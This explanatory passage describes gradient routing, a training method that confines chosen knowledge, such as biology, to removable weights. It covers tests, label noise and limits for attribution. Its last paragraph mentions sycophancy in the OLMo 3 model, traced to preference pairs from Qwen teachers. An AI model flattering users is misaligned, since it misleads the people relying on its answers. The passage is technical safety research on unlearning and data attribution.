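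*Gradient routing*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, works within a single network. The developer labels some of the training data and lets it update only certain weights, which can be deleted later. In an early test, a small model trained on children's stories lost much of its ability to predict stories about forests when the researchers deleted those weights. A later version removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, this version gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering the data did. Recovering the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. The developer has to choose the categories in advance and set aside part of the network, and performance elsewhere is usually somewhat worse.

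Gradient routing tolerates wrong labels because unlabelled examples on the same subject also tend to use the reserved weights. This helps when removing a dangerous ability but is a drawback for attribution. Deleting those weights removes more than the model learned from the labelled examples, so it does not show what the model would have been like without training on those examples.

Neither design would have helped much with the sycophancy in OLMo 3. A developer could have confined all the Qwen pairs to one removable part, but only after suspecting those two teachers. Deleting the part would also have removed anything useful the model had learned from the same 125,000 pairs.
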